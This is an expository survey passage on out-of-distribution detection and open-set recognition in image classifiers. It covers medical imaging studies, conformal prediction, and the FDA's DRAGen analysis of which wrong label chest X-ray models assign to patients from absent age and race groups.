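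Even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that accurate models detect unknown classes well. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, tested networks on species of bird, models of car and variants of aircraft. The hard unknown classes share more visible attributes, such as the shape of a bird's bill, with a known class than the easy ones do. Their strongest networks learned to pack each class tightly and spread the classes apart. These are the AUROCs for the top softmax score:

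| Classes | Easy unknowns, ordinary training | Easy unknowns, compact classes | Hard unknowns, ordinary training | Hard unknowns, compact classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.684 | 0.726 |
| Aircraft | 0.769 | 0.846 | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Cars | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.795 | 0.816 |

The better training helped more with easy unknowns than with hard ones on all three data sets. The car network labelled 93% of known cars correctly, yet its AUROC for hard unknown cars was only 0.816. Most of the improvement came from an existing method. The new part, which adjusts label smoothing for each image, added at most about 0.01. Replacing softmax with the largest logit raised all three results for easy unknowns and lowered all three for hard ones, though only slightly.

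The similarity of unknown classes to the known ones affects detection much more than the number of unknown classes, on which openness depends. Vaze and colleagues found that increasing the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.006, while choosing unknown classes that were similar to the known ones, instead of distant from them, lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06.

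### What training data cannot settle

Learning theory gives a more basic reason for doubt. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proved that detecting unknown classes is not learnable in several settings under the field's usual framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A task is learnable in this framework if some algorithm, given enough training examples, can get as close as one likes to the best possible result in every situation under consideration.

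For example, two hospitals could train the age model on identical X-rays from patients in their 40s and 60s. No one over 70 ever comes to the first hospital, but at the second, 95% of the people whose X-rays look like the 75-year-old's are over 70. The best detector would accept such an X-ray at the first hospital and reject it at the second. Any algorithm that uses only the training data will produce the same detector for both, so that detector will be wrong at one of them, however many more X-rays from patients in their 40s and 60s are added.

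The best reply is that real unknowns may be easier to detect than this. If X-rays of people over 70 never looked like those of younger patients, rejecting everything unlike the training data would work at both hospitals. Fang also points out that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical settings.

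Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that the theory looks pessimistic given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the amount can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the second definition, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. Non-uniform learning doesn't solve the problem of the two hospitals, because no amount of data tells them apart. And if the amount needed depends on the unknown classes, a developer may be unable to tell when there is enough.

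### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a network to separate its known classes does not require it to learn how an input from a new class differs from one that is merely unusual or ambiguous. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the network is uncertain which of its labels to give. Neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class.

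A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Training had not required it to learn how cats differ from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. Using distance to the class means to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Logit scores also fail because familiar images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network's uncertainty about which label to give is justified. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate these photographs from images of unseen classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across a range of networks and unfamiliar image collections, a logit-score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

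The strongest reply is that three classes are too few. A network trained to separate a hundred bird species must learn the features that distinguish them, and those features are likely to help it detect a new species. Vaze and colleagues use this argument to support testing on birds and cars, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. To see how much information large networks hold, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. A real detector can't train on the unknown images, so this classifier's result is roughly the best that any method based on those features could achieve. With the largest network, which was pretrained on images from the internet, the classifier still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on difficult unseen classes.

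That shortfall is fairly small, so most of the information is there. But existing scores did clearly worse than this ideal, because they are computed without information about which features to use. Keeping only the most useful features improved the distance score by more than 0.10 on average, but the useful features for one set of unknown images were the wrong ones for another.

Li and colleagues also examine three remedies that would give a detector more to work with:

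- Training with stand-in outliers improved detection on most tests with new classes, but in their experiment it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose images looked different, for example because of noise.
- An extra "other" label worked only when the unknown images resembled its training examples. A network with labels for keyboards and porcupines learned "other" from cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
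- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how uncertain a model is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, whether or not unknown classes exist.

Even a perfect estimate of how common each input is among the known classes doesn't necessarily give the best detector. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with mean 0 for the known class and mean 2 for the unknown class, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A detector that uses the exact density of the known class rejects values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. Rejecting only high values raises the AUROC to 0.92 because the unknown class tends to have higher values, but someone who has seen only the known class can't tell which direction to choose.

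### From wrong body parts to similar diseases

Results on medical images depend heavily on the kind of unknown input. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, consider a hospital error in which someone tags a knee X-ray as a chest X-ray and the software looks for lung disease in it. They trained a standard chest model with a separate yes-or-no score for each of 14 diseases and for "no finding", then tested it on X-rays of other parts of the body. Without an out-of-distribution detector, the model accepted all of them as chest X-rays.

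| Method | Various body parts | Arms and shoulders | Children's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| Energy | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| Distance to class means | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Trained with photographs as outliers | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| Trained with photographs and other X-rays | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The logit scores were mediocre at telling hands from chests, even though the two look nothing alike. The distance score shows that the network's features contained the difference, but the step from features to logits removed much of it. A detector that works on unrelated photographs can therefore still work poorly in a hospital.

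The last two rows use Wollek and colleagues' own method, which combines training on outliers with a separate rejection threshold for each label, as in the text classifier DOC. In training, the model had to give every label a low score on the outliers. Healthy chests had their own label, "no finding", so the model didn't have to score them low on every label too. About 3,000 outliers were enough, and accuracy on chest diseases stayed about the same. The results still depended on the choice of outliers, since a model trained with only children's hands as outliers detected other hands perfectly but had an AUROC of just 0.71 on various body parts.

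Inputs that look obviously wrong to a person can also get more confident labels than subtle ones. In Chen and colleagues' Baltic zooplankton images, labels for bubbles and fibres had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for organisms missing from training.

An unknown disease that resembles the known ones is usually much harder to detect than an input showing the wrong body part. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues worked with 11,296 fifteen-second recordings of brain activity from 206 people. They treated four common seizure types as known and four rare ones as unknown. As a second test, they left one of the common types out of training in each round.

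| Score | Rare seizure types | Common type left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Largest logit | 0.626 | 0.581 |
| Energy | 0.642 | 0.583 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.561 |
| Distance to class means | 0.662 | 0.544 |

The distance to class means did best on the rare types and worst on the common ones, though the gaps between the leading scores were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. At a threshold that let through 10% of the rare seizures, the best system accepted and correctly labelled only 26% of the known ones. Most patients whose seizure type was missing from the label set had almost none of their recordings rejected, while a few had many rejected.

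Some of this weakness comes from the classifier, which labelled only 55% to 74% of known recordings correctly. Two of the four common types are also "non-specific", a label doctors use when they have no clear evidence for anything narrower. Even the modest success may be overstated, because the rare seizures all came from people the network had never trained on, so the scores may partly reflect differences between people instead of between seizure types.

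*Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) found a similar divide in tabular medical records, where existing methods caught obvious cases but struggled with subtler shifts.

The best score can also differ between regions. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, compared nine scores on models for African and Swedish animals. PostMax, which adjusts the largest logit for the strength of the features, came first for the African model with an AUROC of 0.942 but reached only 0.806 for the Swedish one. NNGuide, which adjusts confidence by the distance to nearby training examples, came first for the Swedish model with 0.978 and reached 0.929 for the African one. Most of the unknown animals were African species such as zebras and giraffes, photographed in the same settings as the known African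 animals, so a detector for the Swedish model could have relied partly on the scenery.

### Sets of labels and the empty set

Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vovk and colleagues, outputs a set of labels instead of one. It comes with a guarantee that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A common version has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on.
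2. Record the score the network gives to the true label of each.
3. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score reaches the threshold.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. With 99 examples set aside, the score of a new input's true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 99 scores, the set misses the true label only when the new score is among the lowest ten, which happens 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but a bad network needs larger sets.

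The guarantee assumes that the new input comes from the same population as the examples set aside. A set drawn from the labels "40s" and "60s" cannot contain the right label for a 75-year-old. If 10% of patients are over 70 and the 90% guarantee holds for everyone else, the sets contain the right label for only 81% of all patients.

The set can also be empty if no label reaches the threshold. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) proposes using the empty set as an "I don't know". This works poorly with ordinary class probabilities, because the inputs most likely to get an empty set are those whose probability is spread evenly over all the labels. Such inputs are ambiguous, so their sets should contain several labels.

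They instead estimate, separately for each class, how common the input's features are among members of that class. The set includes a label unless the input would fall among the least typical fraction α of that class's members. An ambiguous input therefore gets several labels, while an input unlike members of any class gets none.

For the two round clusters from the discussion of reject rules, centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0), α = 0.05 gives each label a circle of radius 2.45 around its centre. The midpoint (2, 0) gets both labels and the far point (10, 0) gets none. The point (4, 2) gets only B, so a member of an absent class that falls there still gets a single wrong label.

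Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the conformal method on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. All 100 images of random noise got an empty set at α = 0.01, a setting that rejects very few familiar images. ImageNet has no label for boxing, and an ordinary network labeled a photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston "volleyball" with a confidence of 0.38. The conformal method gave the photograph an empty set only once α reached 0.55, where it guarantees only 45% coverage for familiar images. Even at α = 0.5, a quarter of the familiar test images got an empty set, so a setting high enough to flag a photograph that resembled the known classes also rejected many familiar images.

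*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) restores the guarantee for some unseen labels by adding a "joker", a symbol that stands for any label not seen so far. The set includes the joker unless there is enough evidence that the input's label has been seen. If there is strong evidence that the label is new, the set can consist of the joker alone. The method divides the permitted error rate α among three kinds of error: mistakes among the seen labels, leaving out the joker when the label is new, and dropping the seen labels when the label is not new. The resulting sets are somewhat more cautious than necessary, by an amount that vanishes as the data grow.

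The method takes its name from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses labels that have occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next label will be new. If 30 of 1,000 plant photographs show a species that appears only once, the chance that the next photograph shows a new species is about 3%. The method suits a collection that keeps growing from the same source. It would not help the age model, whose developers chose only patients in their 40s and 60s. Both labels occur many times in that data, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero, even if many of the patients the model is used on are over 70.

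## 2023 to 2025: the FDA's chest X-ray study of cross-reactivity

When a detector fails to flag an input whose true class is absent, the classifier's forced answer is kept, and the consequences depend on which wrong label it gives. A COVID classifier that tends to label unfamiliar patients "negative" will miss infections, while one that tends to label them "positive" will lead to further tests for healthy people. In their 2024 study at the FDA, Burgon and colleagues tried to predict this tendency in advance, using only a trained model and test images that its developer already has.

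They had practical reasons for not relying on detection. They write that open-set and anomaly methods need an extra classifier or extensive knowledge of the training data, and that checking such methods takes a diverse test set, which medical device developers often can't get. The first objection is too broad, because scores such as the largest logit and the energy need neither. The second applies to every detector, because measuring how many unknown inputs a cut-off catches requires some unknown inputs to test.

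### The patients and the groups left out

The images came from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US repository that had 11,514 suitable patients with complete records. For each patient, the team used one frontal chest X-ray, the one closest in date to a COVID test where possible, and shrank it to 320 by 320 pixels. They kept only images from computed radiography, one type of X-ray equipment, so that differences between machines would not bias the results.

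The models had four tasks with two labels each: sex (female or male), race (Black or white), COVID status (negative or positive) and age group (40s or 60s). These labels combine into 16 subgroups, such as COVID-negative white women in their 60s. The team developed the models using only the 3,728 patients in the repository who belonged to these subgroups. It withheld everyone under 40, in their 50s or aged 70 and over, and everyone whose recorded race was Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, or Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander.

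A withheld patient can therefore belong to an absent class in one task and not in another. The paper gives group size as the reason for choosing the two ages, although its appendix lists people in their 40s as the smallest age group, with 1,504 patients. The choice left a useful gap between the labels, because patients in their 50s fall midway between them.

The team used half of the patients in the 16 subgroups for training, a tenth for choosing models and thresholds, a fifth for the new analysis and a fifth for a final test. They divided the patients this way five times, and each time reshuffled the patients used for training and for choosing models and thresholds five times, which gave 25 splits. They set each task's threshold where the two error rates were about equal, so the threshold should not favour either label.

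For every split, the researchers trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from different random starts and averaged their scores. Averaging matters because two equally accurate copies can have different boundaries between classes. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) measured this on CIFAR-10. Its ResNet-18 networks labelled about 95% of test images correctly, but two copies agreed on only about 84% of artificial images lying between real ones. Two copies of a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, agreed on about 75%.

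### How DRAGen samples the space between patients

The method is called DRAGen, for decision region analysis for generalizability. It has four steps:

1. Pick three patients at random from the same subgroup.
2. Treat their X-rays as three points in the space of all possible images. Three points define a flat plane.
3. Take evenly spaced points on this plane. Each point is a new image that mixes the three X-rays.
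4. Run the model on every mixed image and count the share that gets each label.

The plane comes from Somepalli and colleagues, who used it to draw maps of a network's decision regions. Call the three images x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a long list of pixel values. In simplified form, the construction is:

v = x₂ − x₁

u = x₃ − x₁

c = (u · v) / (v · v)

w = u − c v

mixed image = x₁ + a v + b w

The dot means multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The direction v goes from the first image to the second, and w is the part of the difference between the first and third images that is perpendicular to v. Setting a and b to 0 gives the first patient's X-ray, a = 1 and b = 0 gives the second, and a = c and b = 1 gives the third. Varying a and b from 0 to 1 covers a rectangle.

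As an example, suppose three patients in their 40s have the two-pixel images (1, 1), (5, 1) and (3, 5). Then v = (4, 0), u = (2, 4), c = 0.5 and w = (0, 4), so every mixed image has the form (1 + 4a, 1 + 4b). Five evenly spaced values for each of a and b give 25 images, with pixel values from 1 to 5. Suppose the model outputs "60s" if the second pixel exceeds the first by at least 3, and "40s" otherwise. It labels all three patients correctly. Among the mixed images, (1, 4), (1, 5) and (2, 5) get "60s" and the other 22 get "40s", so the composition of this region is 88% "40s" and 12% "60s".

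All three of the "60s" images lie outside the triangle formed by the patients. They must, because the toy model has a straight boundary, and if the corners of a triangle are on one side of a straight line, so is everything inside it. With a real network, a different label inside the triangle means that the boundary bends between the patients or that the network has mislabelled one of them.

A mixture outside the triangle has a negative weight. For example, the image (1, 5) is half the first patient's image minus half the second's plus all of the third's. *Data Input*, the documentation from DIDSR, the FDA division that built the tool, gives a rectangle as the default shape. If the third image lies above the line between the other two, as it does here, half of the rectangle's area is outside the triangle. About half of the samples therefore subtract at least one patient's image instead of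 blending all three.

The true class of a mixed image is unknown, so Burgon and colleagues drew all three patients from the same subgroup and used its labels as the reference. They took 50 triplets from each of the 16 subgroups, 800 per ensemble, and averaged the compositions. Suppose the regions are 60% "40s" on average for triplets of patients in their 40s, and 85% "60s" for triplets of patients in their 60s. Then (40 + 85) / 2 = 62.5% of the sampled images are labeled "60s". "Preferred class" is the study's term for a label assigned to a disproportionate share of the images.

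The share applies only to the sampled planes. Images of 320 by 320 pixels occupy a space of 102,400 dimensions, and 800 planes cover a tiny part of it. The team stayed near real patients because a network's regions have little structure far from its data. Somepalli and colleagues found that a given network assigned the same one or two labels to nearly all images of random pixels, but that these labels differed between networks. DenseNet labeled them birds, while a vision transformer labeled them frogs or cars.

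### One label dominates in every task

In all four tasks, the models assigned a disproportionately large share of the sampled images to one label. These labels were "white", "60s", "female" and "COVID negative", and they were the same across the data splits. On real patients from the same subgroups, the models were about as accurate for one label as for the other. Burgon and colleagues conclude that ordinary test results could not have revealed the skew.

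The table gives the percentage of patients the models labelled correctly. The first two columns of figures are for patients from the 16 subgroups, and the last is for withheld patients whose correct label was available.

| True class | Evaluation set | Final test set | Withheld patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female (preferred) | 89.9 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Male | 86.6 | 87.1 | 80.4 |
| COVID negative (preferred) | 64.1 | 63.3 | 75.7 |
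| COVID positive | 63.8 | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| White (preferred) | 79.2 | 81.5 | 76.8 |
| Black | 80.0 | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| 60s (preferred) | 79.9 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| 40s | 73.6 | 72.1 | 75.6 |

The conclusion that test results gave no hint is a little too strong. In the final test set, the preferred class has the higher accuracy in all four tasks, so picking the label with the higher accuracy would have identified the same four classes. In the evaluation set, it would have identified three of the four. Most of these gaps are too small to trust, such as 0.9 points for COVID status and 2.6 for race, and a careful developer would probably have ignored them, but DRAGen makes the faint imbalance much more visible.

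In a further trial with more development patients, the team dropped age as an attribute and trained on Black and white patients of all ages. "Female", "white" and "negative" were again the preferred classes, so the preference did not depend on using so few patients for development. Because this trial used the same repository and the same kind of network, it doesn't show whether either one causes the preference.

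### Which labels the absent classes got

Cross-reactivity can be observed directly in patients of the withheld races and ages, who had no correct label. These are the labels the models gave them. The ± figures presumably give the spread across the 25 splits.

| True group | Patients in the repository | Preferred label | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three withheld races | 306 | "white", 71.0% (±5.0) | "Black", 29.0% |
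| Under 40 | 2,340 | "60s", 12.9% (±3.2) | "40s", 87.1% |
| In their 50s | 2,242 | "60s", 56.2% (±5.9) | "40s", 43.8% |
| 70 and over | 3,082 | "60s", 94.5% | "40s", 5.5% (±3.5) |

The race result is the clearest match with the prediction. On an equal mix of Black and white patients from the evaluation set, the models would output "white" about half the time, so 71.0% is a marked lean toward "white". But the result is mainly about Asian patients, who make up 265 of the 306. Only 27 were American Indian or Alaska Native, and 14 were Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. Depending on how the models labelled those 41, the share of Asian patients labelled "white" could be anywhere from 67% (if all 41 were labelled "white") to 82% (if all 41 were labelled "Black").

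For age, the model's choice depends far more on resemblance than on its preferred class, "60s". For patients under 40 and patients aged 70 and over combined, predicting that the model will pick the nearer age group is right 91% of the time, while always predicting "60s" is right only 59% of the time. Burgon and colleagues expected patients to look most like the nearest listed group, and they describe the remaining preference as slight.

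Their evidence is that the models put 12.9% of the youngest patients in the far group but only 5.5% of the oldest. This 7.4-point difference is hardly larger than the 6.3-point difference in the evaluation set, where the models labelled 26.4% of patients in their 40s as "60s" and 20.1% of patients in their 60s as "40s". The two withheld groups also differ in race as well as age. White patients are 71% of the older group and 44% of the younger, so any feature that varies with race could affect the comparison.

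Patients in their 50s are a better test, because neither label is clearly closer to their age. For them, the lean is 56.2%, which is above an even split by about its ± value, so some of the 25 ensembles may well have favoured "40s".

The team's 2023 poster covered only the withheld races and patients in their 50s. Burgon and colleagues concluded from these groups that a sample is more likely to get the preferred class when its true class is not an option. This is not a general rule, because nearly nine in ten of the patients under 40, who were added later, got the other label.

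### Population shift in the same patients

When the models classified withheld patients whose correct label was available, overall AUROC did not fall substantially in any task, but the balance between the two kinds of error changed in two tasks. The models recognised 91.5% of withheld women but 80.4% of withheld men, and 75.7% of COVID-negative patients but 57.2% of positive ones.

In the COVID task, accuracy rose by more than 11 points for negative patients compared with the evaluation set, and fell by nearly 7 for positive patients. The models labeled patients negative more often, and a threshold that had balanced the errors among familiar patients no longer did so.

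The race and age tasks showed little or no such effect. For race, the small difference was in the opposite direction, with 78.6% of Black patients labelled correctly and 76.8% of white patients. The sex and COVID tasks included patients with both an unlisted race and an unlisted age, so Burgon and colleagues suggest that a model's performance begins to fall when two attributes are unfamiliar, but not when only one is.

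The patient counts in the paper's appendix do not support this explanation. Of the 7,786 withheld patients, only 184 had both. If every patient counts equally, a group that small could lower the accuracy for men or for COVID-positive patients by less than three points, but the gaps are 11 and 18 points. The sex and race tasks also used nearly the same patients, since 7,480 of those withheld were Black or white. The difference between the two results must therefore come mostly from the tasks themselves. For the age task, only 122 patients had an unlisted race and a listed age, which is too few to detect a modest preference.

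In five of the six comparisons across both kinds of test, the errors leaned towards the preferred class. With only two labels, chance alone would produce at least five of six about 11% of the time. The sizes of the effects for race, sex and COVID status make chance a less plausible explanation than this figure suggests, but six comparisons on overlapping patients are weak evidence for a general method.

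### Mixed images as evidence about patients

DRAGen's central assumption is that a model treats real patients from unfamiliar groups somewhat as it treats mixtures of familiar ones. Burgon and colleagues acknowledge that the mixtures are not realistic. An average of three chest X-rays shows three faint, overlapping rib cages. Averaging them equally also reduces the typical contrast of fine detail to 58% of the original, if the detail in the three images is unrelated. A network could give such images a particular label because they look washed out, in which case its outputs would not show how it treats older patients or patients of another race.

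The withheld patients are real, and the labels they received mostly leaned the predicted way, so the preference is unlikely to be only a product of blending. But this doesn't explain why the results from the blended images and the withheld patients agree. Mixtures of people in their 60s contain no signs of greater age than the originals, so they can't represent what is distinctive about a 75-year-old. They show how far the label "60s" extends around patients the developer already has, and the absent class may lie in another direction.

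The study also used only one architecture and one repository. The preferred classes stayed constant across splits, which suggests to Burgon and colleagues that something they never varied has a strong influence, such as the network design, the data source or the training method. Work by Somepalli and colleagues suggests that the design matters. On the same plane through three CIFAR-10 images, their vision transformers consistently had a region labelled "automobile", while convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-18, had none. A developer using a transformer therefore can't assume that "white" or "60s" would also be its preferred classes.

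The team found that compositions barely changed beyond 50 triplets per subgroup, but more triplets would not make up for a lack of patients. The smallest subgroup, COVID-negative Black men in their 40s, had 87 patients, of whom about 17 would be in the fifth used for sampling. Fifty triplets have 150 places, so each of these men would appear about nine times on average. Fifty triplets are therefore enough to describe the 17 men sampled. It is still unknown how many patients would be needed to describe the wider group.

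The published results also cover labels, not confidence, so a developer can't tell from them whether a confidence threshold would have caught the forced answers. Burgon and colleagues did look at confidence in a different experiment, on COVID status, described in an abstract for the FDA's 2023 science forum. They mixed X-rays from patients of different sexes and races and checked whether the model became less confident. Its confidence on the mixtures was roughly the average of its confidence on the groups they came from, and no mixture caused a dramatic drop. If that holds more widely, low confidence would not flag such images. The experiment did not include absent classes, though, because every patient is either COVID positive or negative.

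Finally, DRAGen cannot rank models. If one model assigns 80% of the sampled images to its preferred class and another assigns 60% to its own, the second does not necessarily generalise better. Burgon and colleagues say that comparing how well models generalise would require knowing how far each model's structured regions and the intended population extend beyond the model's data, and there is no accurate way to measure distance in that space.

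### The software and its use

The FDA offers DRAGen as free software in a catalogue of tools for assessing new medical devices. The catalogue page is dated 19 September 2025, but the tool is older. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a code release on 27 July 2023, and the FDA's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity* cites the catalogue entry with the year 2024.

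A user supplies a trained model, a set of images and a table of each patient's class and subgroup. The software returns the composition of the sampled regions and plots them. The FDA says it is meant to show whether a model is more likely to make false positives or false negatives on new populations, particularly when test data are scarce. An outside evaluator could also run it, because it needs no information about how the developer trained the model.

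According to the same page, DRAGen works only with two-label image models saved in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks. The FDA has tested the software only on Linux and does not know how many samples a reliable estimate requires, in total or for each subgroup.

DRAGen currently handles only two labels, so it cannot analyse many of the cases in which it is hardest to guess which label a model will choose when none is correct. These include the skin-cancer programs described earlier, which chose among nine labels for a scar or a patch of eczema. The plane can be drawn for more than two labels, as Somepalli and colleagues did for networks with ten.

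The default threshold can also mislead users. DIDSR's documentation gives it as 0.5, but the study chose a threshold for each task to balance the two error rates. If a disease model's error rates balance at a threshold of 0.3, using 0.5 will make it output "negative" more often for both real and mixed images, and the plots may show "negative" as the preferred class only because of the threshold. A user who wants to repeat the FDA analysis has to find the balanced threshold first.

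FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* warns companies that the agency has not qualified the listed tools as official development tools for medical devices or evaluated whether they suit a specific context of use.

Only the original team seems to have published tests of the method so far. *A tool for the assessment of AI generalizability via decision space composition* (Burgon, Petrick and colleagues, 2024) applied DRAGen to a COVID classifier that was about equally accurate for positive and negative patients on its original test set. The sampled regions indicated an imbalance, and accuracy did differ between the two groups on data from outside the development and test sets. This is a second success for the COVID task, but it concerns population shift, not absent classes. The evidence on absent classes still comes from the first study, which withheld races and ages.

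There is also little sign that others have adopted the software. In late summer 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed its page on the code-sharing site GitHub with three stars (bookmarks by other users) and no forks (copies for further development), and the code had last been changed in March 2024. Companies could be running it privately, which these counts would not show.

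## 2023 to 2026: what decides which wrong label comes out

Burgon and colleagues could identify a preferred class in each task but could not explain what made it the preferred one. Research on other classifiers suggests three explanations for why an input of an absent class gets one wrong label and not another:

- Similarity: the input gets the label of the listed class it most resembles. Different absent classes should therefore get different labels.
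- A default: a network that can make little of an input falls back on a constant guess. Very strange inputs should then all drift towards the same output, whatever they show.
- Region size: some labels take up more of the space of possible inputs near the training data. Those labels should collect more of the absent classes, even when the resemblance is no closer.

Each explanation can be stated in terms of the formula for a logit, w_i · f(x) + b_i. Similarity depends on how well the features f(x) match the weights w_i. If the features shrink towards zero, the constants b_i determine the default label. Region size is the share of nearby inputs for which label i has the largest logit. The explanations can therefore all be true of one model, and which one matters most can vary between inputs.

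### The closest listed class

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species that is not among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The correct label is "coral reef", for the background, but the classifier outputs "rock beauty", the closest fish on the list.

To find such errors in 962 models without a panel of experts, they wrote a program that checks each wrong answer in three steps:

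1. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, finds the ten training images most similar to the misclassified one. The program continues only if at least one of them belongs to the same group of easily confused classes as the model's answer. Peychev and colleagues had drawn up 161 such groups by hand.
2. The program collects possible names for the object. Some are ImageNet labels from the same group, and others are related terms from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree.
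3. CLIP chooses the name that fits the picture best. If that name is not an ImageNet label, the program concludes that the model gave an unlisted object the label of a similar class.

For one large vision transformer, the program put 49 of 378 errors (13%) in this category. Experts who had examined the same errors put 54 (14%) there. Only 20 errors were in both groups. The program attributed 11 of the experts' 54 to misleading context and 9 to confusion between listed classes, and left 14 unexplained.

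Neither percentage measures how often similarity decides the label, because the category includes only answers that resemble the object. If the model had called the butterflyfish a "bookcase", the error would have gone into another category. A fair test has to start with inputs known to belong to an absent class and measure similarity without using the model's answer. Such a test is possible with age. In the FDA study, the model chose the nearer age group for 91% of the patients who were under 40 or at least 70.

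### The best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs often approach a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the output that would give the network the lowest average loss on the training set if it gave the same output for every input.

For a classifier, that guess depends on how common each class is and how the loss weights it. Let f_i be the share of training examples with label i. If the model always outputs the probabilities p_1 to p_K, its average loss is

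−(f_1 log p_1 + … + f_K log p_K)

This is smallest when each p_i equals f_i. If 61% of the training patients are in their 60s, the best constant guess is 0.61 for "60s" and 0.39 for "40s". A class-balanced loss weights each example's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its class. Every class then counts equally, so the best constant guess is 1/K for every label.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, with image and text networks and three kinds of loss. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of ImageNet classes, blurred faces, skin photographs from other countries and product reviews by other customers. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The network's outputs generally came closer to the constant when the inputs were easier to tell apart from the training data.

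Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the network's trained layers, which respond strongly to only a few directions in their input. Unfamiliar inputs tend to lie partly outside those directions, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. When they calculated the output with no signal reaching a late layer, it closely matched the best constant guess.

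In the age model, the constants for a 61% to 39% split would favour "60s" by 0.45 on the logit scale. Suppose an X-ray's features favour "40s" by 2. The total then favours "40s" by 1.55, so the model outputs "40s". If heavy blurring shrinks the features' contribution to 0.3, the total favours "60s" by 0.15 and the model outputs "60s", even though the features still favour "40s".

However, these experiments did not include absent classes. A sketch of a listed animal still has a correct label, so the experiments test population shift, and the result applies to forced answers only by analogy. CIFAR-10 also has the same number of images in each class, so the best constant guess gives equal probability to every class. Drifting towards that guess lowers the model's confidence but doesn't determine which label the model ranks first.

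Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images altered to mislead a digit classifier produced larger features and moved its outputs away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but gave higher ages when they were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the resemblance to old skin affected its output more than the tendency to revert to the constant did.

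A developer can also choose a safer default. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each answer, where the right class earned 1, a wrong class −4 and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier given the same choice never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

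### When outputs converge and when they diverge

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that networks revert to a constant under some conditions and diverge under others, which would explain the apparent conflict with the theorem that ReLU networks become certain of one label far from the data. Networks diverge if they predict an unbounded number from a few input variables and have no normalisation layers. For example, the output of a ReLU network trained to compute x² between −3 and 3 continues in a straight line outside that range. Softmax outputs cannot grow without limit, normalisation keeps a network's internal values bounded, and with high-dimensional inputs the features may fade until little more than the constants remains.

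This doesn't fully resolve the conflict for classifiers, because a probability capped at 1 can still approach 1, as the ReLU theorem proves. Normalisation also doesn't seem necessary for reversion, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with and without it. Whether the features grow or shrink matters more. In the theorem, every pixel is multiplied by an increasing number, which makes the features grow, whereas the blurring, noise and changes of style that Kang and colleagues tested mostly made them shrink.

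Rocha and colleagues add that convergence may be the more dangerous of the two, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an absurd one. The same could be true of labels. Nobody would be surprised to see "60s" on a blurred X-ray from a hospital where most patients are in their 60s.

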